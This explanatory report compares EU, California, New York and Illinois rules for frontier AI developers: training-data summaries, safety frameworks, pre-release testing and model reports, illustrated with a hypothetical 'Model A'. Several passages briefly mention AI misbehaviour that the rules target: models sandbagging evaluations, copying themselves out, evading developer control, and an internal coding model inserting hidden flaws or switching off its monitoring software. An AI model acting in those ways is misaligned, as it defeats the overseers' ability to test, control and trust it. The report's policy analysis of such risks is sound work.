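Governor Newsom signed California's separate law on training data, AB 2013, in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites, covering twelve topics (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). These include the data's sources, when the developer collected it, whether collection continues, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, according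 to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). The law has no compute threshold, so it applies to Model B as well as Model A.

Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies working to comply, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, an AI policy group that supports the law. But a statement can address every topic in very little detail. The state has no template like the EU's. Developers can give the amount of data as a general range, and they don't have to list the websites they scraped. A novelist could learn from such a statement that the developer trained on copyrighted books, but not whether her own were among them.

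Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's Attorney General in December 2025 over the state's training data law, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. It mainly argues that the law forces it to speak and takes away valuable property by making its secrets public.

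On 4 March 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not yet shown that it was likely to prove the law unconstitutional, Insurance Journal reported. In May, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to overturn the ruling, which it called "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). CAIDP expected the appeals court to issue an opinion before the end of 2026. If the court accepts the free-speech argument, developers could try it against the state frontier laws, which also require them to publish information.

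Those frontier laws add almost no disclosure requirements for training data. A basic transparency report under SB 53 covers things like the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses. New York and Illinois take the same approach. None of the three requires developers to publish their training compute, and Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's models was voluntary.

### What the company would publish for Model A

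Suppose Model A's developer trained on 33 trillion tokens of text without repeating any, and that 15 trillion of them came from public datasets. Its main entries might look like this:

| Subject | EU summary | California statement |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | A general range, such as 30 to 40 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each text dataset above 450 billion tokens; general description of the rest | Common Crawl and other public datasets, as sources |
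| Licensed data | Yes, for text and images | Yes, the company bought or licensed some datasets |
| Scraped data | Name and behaviour of the crawler; June 2019 to October 2026; downloadable list of 1.2 million domains | The public web, as a source; June 2019 to October 2026; collection continues |
| User data | Yes, from the company's chatbot | Yes, the datasets contain personal information |
| Synthetic data | Yes, with the name of the company's previous model | Yes |
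| Copyright | How the company found and respected opt-outs | Yes, the datasets contain copyrighted works |
| Filtering | Measures against illegal content | How the company cleaned and processed the data, and why |

The 450 billion figure is 3% of the 15 trillion tokens of public text. Model B trained on more tokens than Model A and from a different mix of datasets, so it needs its own EU summary. Both summaries must be online by 1 March 2027.

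Of all the entries, the company's lawyers are most likely to resist the domain list, because none of its competitors seems to have provided one. Now that the AI Office can enforce the duty, copying OpenAI's approach would be risky, and publishing the list would be the safer choice.

### Britain's reports on copyright and AI

Copyright and AI became a major dispute while the UK Parliament was debating the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act as passed does not require disclosure of training data. It required the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. The report was due within nine months of the Act's passage on 19 June 2025, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*. Ministers published both documents on 18 March 2026, the last day allowed.

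The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 11,520 consultation responses. The government had originally favoured letting developers mine copyright works unless the owner opted out, much as the EU does, along with transparency measures. Most respondents rejected that option, and the government no longer prefers it.

Most respondents also wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training material. The creative industries strongly supported mandatory standards, while technology companies wanted high-level commitments led by industry. The government accepted that more transparency would help rights holders, but it proposed only to watch how other countries' rules work and to develop best practice with industry and experts, which would inform "any future potential legislation". A week earlier the House of Lords had called for mandatory transparency,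 and HSF Kramer's *UK Government Report on Copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* found little as concrete in the government's report. The UK has not since introduced a duty to disclose these sources.

The UK government's companion impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sets out the likely costs and benefits of the options and where more evidence is needed. Meanwhile, British rights holders can read the EU summaries, which are public and cover the same models.

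### How much detail is enough?

Rights holders want to find out whether a developer used their work, which is hard to prove when only the developer can see the dataset. In a recent EU case, Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court referred several questions to the EU's Court of Justice, including some about training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the Court in November to treat the training questions as hypothetical and inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The Court doesn't have to follow this advice.

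Researchers want companies to disclose numbers as well as names. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for using broad ranges in place of the precise figures it had proposed on the size and composition of datasets. The ranges are too broad to be of much use for frontier models. Maynard found that SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, falls into the same range for the amount of training text as Gemini 3 Pro. No one outside the company audits the answers either. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief to the Ninth Circuit, argues more broadly that the public needs to know how companies build systems that are becoming part of everyday life online.

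Developers reply that their datasets are trade secrets, which xAI says are valuable "precisely because they are not public". The argument is strong for the exact mix of sources and the filtering methods. Finding a good mix takes many expensive experiments, which a competitor that knew the mix could skip. The argument is much weaker for the names of public websites, which any competitor can crawl. The EU template already lets developers keep the mix secret and requires only the names.

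Developers also cite security. An attacker who knew exactly which sites a developer scrapes could plant text there to influence the next model (data poisoning). A list of domains might help the attacker a little, but anyone can already guess that developers scrape the largest sites, and many developers openly use Common Crawl. The security case for keeping the filters secret is stronger, because an attacker who knew them could write text that gets through.

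Lawsuits give developers another reason to be vague. If developers listed the domains they scraped, thousands of website owners would learn that they might have a claim. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training appeared in the summaries it read in August.

Making the Commission's "upon request" recommendation compulsory would address some of these concerns. A publisher could ask about its own domain and get a yes or no, and the developer would not have to give competitors or attackers a full list. This would not help researchers, or an author whose books reached the dataset through a pirate site. It would also depend on developers answering honestly, because the AI Office does not check whether they used particular works.

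The EU may change its rules. The European Parliament has called for stronger transparency, as the European Commission (2026) acknowledged in its formal reply in July. In September the Commission opened a copyright consultation, with a deadline of 3 November, that covers the use of protected works in AI (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). Any new law would probably come too late for Model A's launch, but the Commission can revise the template without one.

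## Writing and publishing a safety framework

A safety framework sets out what the developer will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, so the developer has to write it well before release. California already requires large developers to have one, New York will from 1 January 2027, and Illinois from 2028. In the EU, developers that sign the Code of Practice commit to writing one. The Code is fairly specific about what the framework must contain, while the states leave most of the content to the developer but require the developer to follow it.

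### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. A company that signs and follows it can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than one that proves compliance some other way. The AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken the Act, because adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" under the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

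*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission page, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter applies only to systemic-risk models, so it matters to only a few of them. xAI signed only that chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list.

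The Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to assess and reduce the model's risks, but it doesn't mention a safety framework. A company that hasn't signed the Code can show compliance through "other appropriate methods" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with the Code's, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. A non-signatory will probably write something close to a framework anyway and then have to justify each difference from the Code.

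### What the Code requires in a framework

Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must address four named risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to build or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance by finding software flaws automatically.
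- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The sample framework wording in METR (2025) singles out the same four risks because their effects can cascade, be far out of proportion to the number of people responsible, or be hard to contain. The developer must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

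For each of the four, the developer defines risk levels, which the Code calls tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must lie beyond the model's current abilities. A developer might put a model that helps amateurs carry out known cyberattacks in tier 1, one that finds and exploits new flaws unaided in tier 2, and one that takes over a well-defended network unaided in tier 3. If Model A is in tier 2, the developer must already have defined tier 3 and outlined the safeguards a tier 3 model would need. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

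The developer then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin, because testers may not have found everything the model can do and safeguards can fail. For example, a company that considers a model too dangerous if it can complete half of a set of attack tasks might act once the model completes a third. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. It must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then assess it again.

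This comes close to the promise companies made in Seoul to stop if they could not keep a risk tolerable. But the Code also lets the developer choose the acceptable level of risk, though the developer has to justify the choice to the AI Office.

The Code suggests safeguards but doesn't require a particular set. A developer can filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what users ask for, or give access only to vetted customers at first. The safeguards it picks must withstand people's attempts to get around them. For security, the developer states which attackers it aims to keep out. These must include outsiders roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must also include insiders, including AI models trying to copy themselves out of the company. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model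 that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

The framework must also assign responsibility for this work. A company can satisfy the Code by giving oversight to a board committee, making the heads of research or product responsible for managing the risks, and appointing a separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, to monitor them. That executive must not also run research or product development. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, assures the board that the process works.

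Suppose the company behind Model A has signed the Code. It decided on 1 September 2026 to train the model and notified the Commission two weeks later, on the last day allowed.

| Step | Deadline in the Code | Date for Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the framework | Four weeks after notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | 13 October 2026 |
| Give the AI Office an unredacted copy | Five business days after approval | 20 October 2026 |
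| Reassess the framework | Within 12 months of release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it | 1 March 2028 |

A company with an older systemic-risk model should already have a framework and would update it for Model A. The reassessment covers whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company followed it. The company must record each departure from the framework and the reason for it. A serious incident or near miss can bring the reassessment forward, even if it involved a similar model from another developer. Each update needs a version number and a log of what changed and why.

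The public may see much less of the framework than the AI Office does. Signatories publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

### Catastrophic risk in the state laws

The three states build their frameworks around a single term, catastrophic risk. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

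- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. It leaves out risks from information that the public can easily find elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. California and New York also don't count falls in share prices toward the damage threshold.

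The state definition is narrower than the EU's list. If a criminal gang used Model A to write malware but directed every step of the attack itself, this would probably fall outside the state definition because humans were overseeing the model. Under the Code, it would count as cyber offence. A million separate frauds of $2,000 each would cost $2 billion but would be hard to describe as a single incident. The states cover mass manipulation only if it leads to one of the listed events.

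### What the states require in a framework

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and testing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards based on the results;
4. reviewing the results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
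5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company internally so that staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

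California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects. The New York State Senate's text requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, one of its few departures from California's wording. New York's new oversight office can also issue rules to implement the law and may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power over a framework's contents.

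All three states require the developer to publish the whole framework on its website and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer could therefore change its framework the day before a launch and publish the change four weeks after the launch. The Code sets a shorter deadline, requiring the developer to send the AI Office an update within five business days.

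Developers may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Illinois's list of subjects matches California's, so the framework that Model A's developer already needs in California should serve in Illinois with little change. The state laws require the framework to cover only Model A, but the Code requires it to cover Model B too, unless the Commission accepts that Model B presents no systemic risk.

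### Binding promises and vague ones

The states let developers set their own thresholds and safeguards, so a framework's requirements depend on how the developer words it. In all three states, a company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms this for Illinois.

Safety framework rules give legal force to documents that companies could previously ignore. They also let requirements keep up with the technology, because a developer can rewrite a threshold much faster than a legislature can. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own practices because they have most of the expertise.

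A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. A developer that promises to delay any release until outside experts have tested the model for six weeks breaks the law if it releases the model after five. A competitor that promises "appropriate external input where feasible" can do almost anything. The list of ten subjects still leaves room for vague promises. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), another law firm's briefing, notes that the required passage on third parties is a "self-described policy commitment", so a company decides how much outside testing to promise.

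Some rules discourage vague frameworks. New York's requirement to write "in detail" gives its Attorney General grounds to object to an empty document. The states also prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the Code's tiers must be measurable. However, a company could give the AI Office a detailed framework in confidence and publish a vaguer one in the US. The Carnegie report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices that California still faces.

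Britain's only counterpart is the Seoul commitments. A company that breaks them may face embarrassment, but no British authority can penalise it or require it to publish or follow a framework.

### How good are the published frameworks?

Most comparisons check the companies' documents against a list of good practices. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches the safety measures in the Code's third draft to commitments and practices at leading developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) assesses eight companies against the final Code. One of its criteria is whether a company classifies the known risks that apply to its models. The indicator lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

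Those five frameworks date from before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show whether the law has made companies more precise or more cautious in what they promise. Comparing documents also can't show whether a company follows its framework when a launch is due. A dispute over an OpenAI model raised that question five weeks after the law took effect.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says this was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold.

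The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework calls for extra safeguards to stop models with high cyber capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

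OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it published with the model.

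Critics disagreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a breach would be all the more embarrassing because SB 53 demands so little: a company picks its own safety plan, can change it when necessary, and only has to follow it and be honest about it.

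The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so the complaint had no public resolution. If a case like this reached court, a judge would have to decide what the framework required, and OpenAI's good faith might not protect it. SB 53 excuses reasonable, good-faith statements that turn out to be misleading but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework.

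The Midas Project's best point is that OpenAI wrote the clause and could have amended it before the launch. It is much harder for an outsider to judge whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. The case also reveals an incentive against caution. OpenAI exposed itself to the complaint by classifying the model cautiously, while a company that waited for definitive evidence would not have been required to add the extra safeguards.

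### One clause for Model A, written two ways

Suppose Model A's developer is drafting the part of its framework on cyberattacks. A vague version might read:

> We will not release a model with dangerous cyber capabilities unless we have put appropriate safeguards in place.

A checkable version takes more words:

> Before release, we run the model ten times, with refusals removed, against the simulated company network in Annex 1. If it takes full control of the network in two or more runs without human help, we will not release it until a team independent of the product division has spent at least 200 hours attacking our safeguards, and no method the team finds gets answers to more than 5% of the 500 prohibited requests in Annex 2. The chief risk officer records the results and the decision before release.

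In testing, Model A takes control of the network in four out of ten runs. The independent team finds a method that gets the model to answer 45 of the 500 requests, or 9%. Despite these results, the company releases the model on 1 March.

California's Attorney General could prove a breach of the checkable clause with the test log, the team's report and the release date. Under the vague clause, the company would reply that its safeguards stop most attacks and that its own experts considered them appropriate. The state would need its own experts to argue otherwise, and might lose. It could win easily only in an extreme case, such as a release with no safeguards.

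The AI Office could act on the vague clause sooner if the company had signed the Code, because it would have received the framework months before the launch. It could object that the clause contains no measurable tier. California could try to argue that the framework does not describe how the company sets thresholds, but a sentence explaining that a safety board decides case by case might be enough to answer that.

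The checkable clause has weaknesses too. Model A might do badly on the simulated network, and so pass the test, but still be very good at finding flaws in ordinary software. The company could allow for judgment without weakening the clause by letting the chief risk officer treat a model as dangerous even if it passes, but never as safe if it fails. If publishing the annexes would help attackers, the company could redact them, and the full text would still be on file if the Attorney General sued the company.

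## Testing the model and reporting the results at release

Only the EU legally requires developers to test a model for severe risks before releasing it, and only for systemic-risk models. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish what their own tests found, but set no standard for the tests. The US federal government and the UK require neither testing nor publication.

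### The duty in Article 55

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The developer must also carry out and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming.

The article doesn't give a deadline for the evaluation. The timing comes from the preamble, which calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*). A recital can't create a duty by itself, but a developer would still have only a weak argument for releasing a model first and testing it later. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks already applies on release day, and a developer with no test results could hardly claim to have met it.

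The EU AI Act requires a developer that follows neither the Code of Practice nor a harmonised European standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

### The Code's procedure, step by step

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers systemic-risk models, sets out a procedure for meeting Article 55. Signatories must complete it before release and repeat it if something later undermines the conclusions. During training, they also run lighter, mostly automated tests at points they choose in advance, such as each doubling of training compute.

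The company behind Model A would start by listing the systemic risks, which always include the four named ones (weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation). It would look for others by considering risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It would then write scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm. In one, a criminal gang might use Model A to find a flaw in hospital scheduling software and shut down forty hospitals at once.

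Next, the company gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model. It might review research and past incidents, interview experts, or check what rival models can already do. The company uses this evidence to design its tests. For example, if most hospitals run ten-year-old software, a test against modern, well-defended software would understate the danger.

The company then evaluates the model itself. The Code lets the developer choose its methods, such as question sets, simulations and red-teaming, but some of the testing must be open-ended so that testers can explore behaviour nobody predicted. Question sets are cheap but mostly measure knowledge. Human uplift studies measure the real risk more directly. They compare how far one group of volunteers gets on a task with the model's help and how far another gets without it, but they are slow and expensive.

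Testers can easily underestimate a model, so the Code requires elicitation, which is technical work to bring out everything the model can do. The developer must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and must give it the kind of tools that customers will connect it to. If criminals would let a model run for three days with hacking software, a one-hour test without tools isn't enough. The developer must also use methods that make it harder for the model to underperform on purpose (sandbagging).

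The results must be accurate, apply outside the test and be reproducible. One common threat to accuracy is a small sample. Model A's developer has promised to act if the model takes over a simulated network in at least two of ten runs. Suppose a model's true success rate is one in four, above that threshold. The probability that it succeeds no more than once, and so passes, is:

0.75^10 + 10 × 0.25 × 0.75^9 ≈ 0.06 + 0.19 ≈ 0.24

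The test would miss this model about a quarter of the time. With a hundred runs and a threshold of twenty successes, it would miss the model about a tenth of the time. Meanwhile, an attacker who could afford ten attempts would have a 94% chance of breaking in at least once. (These figures assume that the runs are independent.)

The company must also test its safeguards, and the more its decision depends on them, the more thorough the testing must be. Model A takes over the network in four runs out of ten, so the case for releasing it depends on the safeguards. In the first round, the independent team found a way to get answers to 9% of the prohibited requests, above the company's limit of 5%.

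After testing, the company estimates how likely and how severe each risk is. It might estimate a 1% to 2% chance each year of an attack costing between €500 million and €2 billion, or an expected cost of €5 million to €40 million a year. Under the Code, it could also describe the risk as "unlikely, high impact". The AI Office can question numbers more easily than descriptions, but nobody can check them against experience if the event has never happened.

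Finally, the company compares its findings with the acceptance criteria in its safety framework, including the safety margin. It may go ahead only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. At 9%, Model A fails. Suppose the company then adds a filter that screens the model's answers. When it tests again, the team's best method gets answers to only 15 of the 500 requests, or 3%, so the company can now justify a release under its own rules.

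### Time, compute and access for the evaluators

The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and test methods. This is not a minimum, so a company could take less time if it could explain why. A new test, or an uplift study that needs volunteers, will often take longer.

The evaluators also need:

- the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers);
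- where appropriate, the model's internal workings, such as its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input;
- information such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data and past test results;
- enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats;
- enough staff and engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that have artificially lowered the scores.

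The last item matters because a broken tool can make the model look safer than it is. If the tool stops the model from opening a file, for example, the log records a failed attack.

Each evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code suggests a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, three years' work in the field, or having designed a well-known evaluation. This applies both to in-house teams and to the outside evaluators that the Code normally requires.

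### A lighter path for similar models

The Code reduces the work required for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a "safe reference model". The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk.

A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have passed the full procedure, with its model report already at the AI Office. The developer must also know it well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

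1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

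A model that qualifies on a given risk doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies on every risk, its developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its model report and the public summary of that report.

Model B could benefit from this, since it is smaller and less capable than Model A. But the two models launch on the same day, and Model A can't serve as a reference until the AI Office has received Model A's report. The company should therefore send that report about a week early, or compare Model B with an older model. It should also give Model B the new answer filter, because a weaker model without the filter could be more dangerous than a stronger model with it.

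If Model A later lost its status as a safe reference, perhaps after a serious incident, the company would have six months to find another reference for Model B or complete the steps it had skipped.

The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold within a few years. The lighter path eases that problem for a developer that already has a suitable reference model, but a new company whose first model crosses the threshold has no other model of its own to compare it with.

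### What the states require of tests

None of the three state laws contains a similar procedure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its own framework, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. New York and Illinois require the same four summaries.

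None of these rules sets a minimum length for tests, a standard for eliciting a model's capabilities, or qualifications for testers. A company whose framework promises three days of automated questions can comply by running them and reporting the results accurately.

A developer would still find it hard to avoid testing altogether. Its framework must describe how it assesses whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold and how it reviews the results before release. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also discourages developers from exaggerating what a weak test shows. For example, a company would be taking a legal risk if it asked its model fifty questions about viruses and then announced that the model could not help anyone build a biological weapon.

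The argument for the states' approach is that nobody yet knows which tests best predict real harm, so a law that fixed the methods could soon require bad ones. The EU deals with this by requiring the "state of the art", a standard that rises as methods improve but is open to dispute about what it includes. Ziosi and others conclude in a Carnegie Endowment report that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. That seems right, because disclosure is only as useful as the tests behind it, and a careless developer can currently comply with California's law with much less work than a careful one.

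### The model report and the transparency report

A developer that has signed the Code and is large enough for the state laws to apply must produce two main documents about the risks of Model A.

| | EU model report | State transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | AI Office | The public |
| Deadline | By release, with a possible delay of 15 business days | Before or at release |
| Test results | All relevant results, with methods and scoring | Summaries |
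| Examples from tests | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | None |
| Reasons for release | Detailed justification, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold | None |
| Safeguards | All of them, with their limitations | Steps taken to follow the framework |
| Future plans | How the developer expects to develop the model over the next six months | None |
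| Redactions | Only if national security law requires them | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties |
| Updates | When the justification weakens, and every six months for the most capable models | A new report for each substantially modified version |

The AI Office can use the random samples to check the developer's interpretation. Suppose the developer reports that Model A failed 95% of its biology tasks. If three of the five samples show the model refusing to answer, the score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. The AI Office can then ask for a larger set of samples.

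The developer can send the model report, which contains the detailed evidence, up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith. But it must send an interim report without delay. This must explain the reasons for release, including why the developer thinks the risks are acceptable, and describe any developments that change the wider risk landscape, such as a much more efficient way of training models.

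A company that hasn't signed the Code doesn't have to write a model report, but it must describe its evaluations in its technical documentation. Signatories keep their technical documentation for at least ten years after release.

In the state report, every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Only large developers must also include the risk summaries. All three states let a company include this information in a system card, a document that developers commonly publish with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and tests. The Illinois bill also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so a scanned PDF probably wouldn't qualify.

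The state laws require developers to publish information about a model when they release it. Under the Code, a signatory gives one regulator far more detail, but it publishes a summary of its model report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. European researchers may therefore learn more about Model A from the report California requires than from anything published under EU rules.

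### Risks from internal use

Neither document tells the public much about what a model does inside the company before release. In California, large developers normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary each quarter of "any assessment" they have made of the catastrophic risks of using their frontier models internally. Suppose 2,000 engineers have used Model A since December 2026 to write code, including code for the company's security systems. The company might assess whether the model could insert a hidden flaw or switch off the software that monitors it.

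The word "any" leaves a gap, because a company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. However, the company must describe in its framework how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and it must follow that framework. It would produce regular summaries if it committed to an assessment before each wider internal rollout, but might produce none if it committed to an assessment "when warranted".

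In California, a company can choose a different reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. New York and Illinois have similar duties, but the New York State Senate's text requires the state office to agree to any other schedule, and the Illinois bill also mentions the agency's agreement. All three states exempt the summaries from public records laws. New York's office can pass them to other government bodies.

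The EU has no equivalent of the quarterly summary. The model report describes how the company has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models, but it isn't due until release, which may come earlier than many developers expect. Under Recital 97, a model can count as placed on the market once its developer uses it in its own system. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the recital's exception for purely internal processes does not cover systemic-risk models. If the company gave its Dublin staff a coding assistant built on Model A in December, the Commission could argue that the full assessment and the model report were due then. A court might disagree, and the research exception could still apply. A cautious company would complete the procedure before using the model widely in its European offices, or keep early use outside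 the EU.

### What could still stop a release

None of these governments requires a licence to release a frontier model, so a company does not have to wait for an official to approve its tests. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the US state laws as focused on transparency and reporting "rather than substantive restrictions on model development and deployment".

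New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a licence, because a large developer may not deploy a frontier model there unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the state's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Neither text lets officials reject the statement because a model is dangerous. The developer must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the information materially changes.

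The company's own rules are a more serious obstacle. The Code does not allow a signatory to release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, and state laws make a company's promises in its framework enforceable. If the second round of tests on Model A had again produced 9%, the company would have had to postpone the launch or break its framework. It could have changed the framework first, but it would have had to disclose and justify the change.

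Once a model is released, the Commission can also request information, demand access to the model or recall it. It has had these powers since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company that releases a model with poor evidence therefore risks having to withdraw it from customers who already depend on it.

### Evidence from published system cards

There is little evidence yet on whether system cards meet these requirements, and most of it predates them. Stelling and colleagues compared companies' documents with the Code's third draft and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. So the Code largely builds on what some developers already did or promised. But a relevant passage doesn't prove that a company does everything the measure requires, and the researchers did not assess legal compliance.

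*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a less favourable picture of disclosure in general. It scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, risks and use. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had added questions and companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean the same firms became more secretive. The index covers much more than safety testing, but the spread between companies supports the states' claim that voluntary reporting was inconsistent.

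The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is a useful case because SB 53 already applied. Publication partly worked as California intended, because the system card disclosed OpenAI's cautious cybersecurity rating and the Midas Project could then compare the release with OpenAI's framework. But readers could not check OpenAI's conclusion that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Random samples from the tests might have helped, though California law doesn't require them.

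### Limits of the tests

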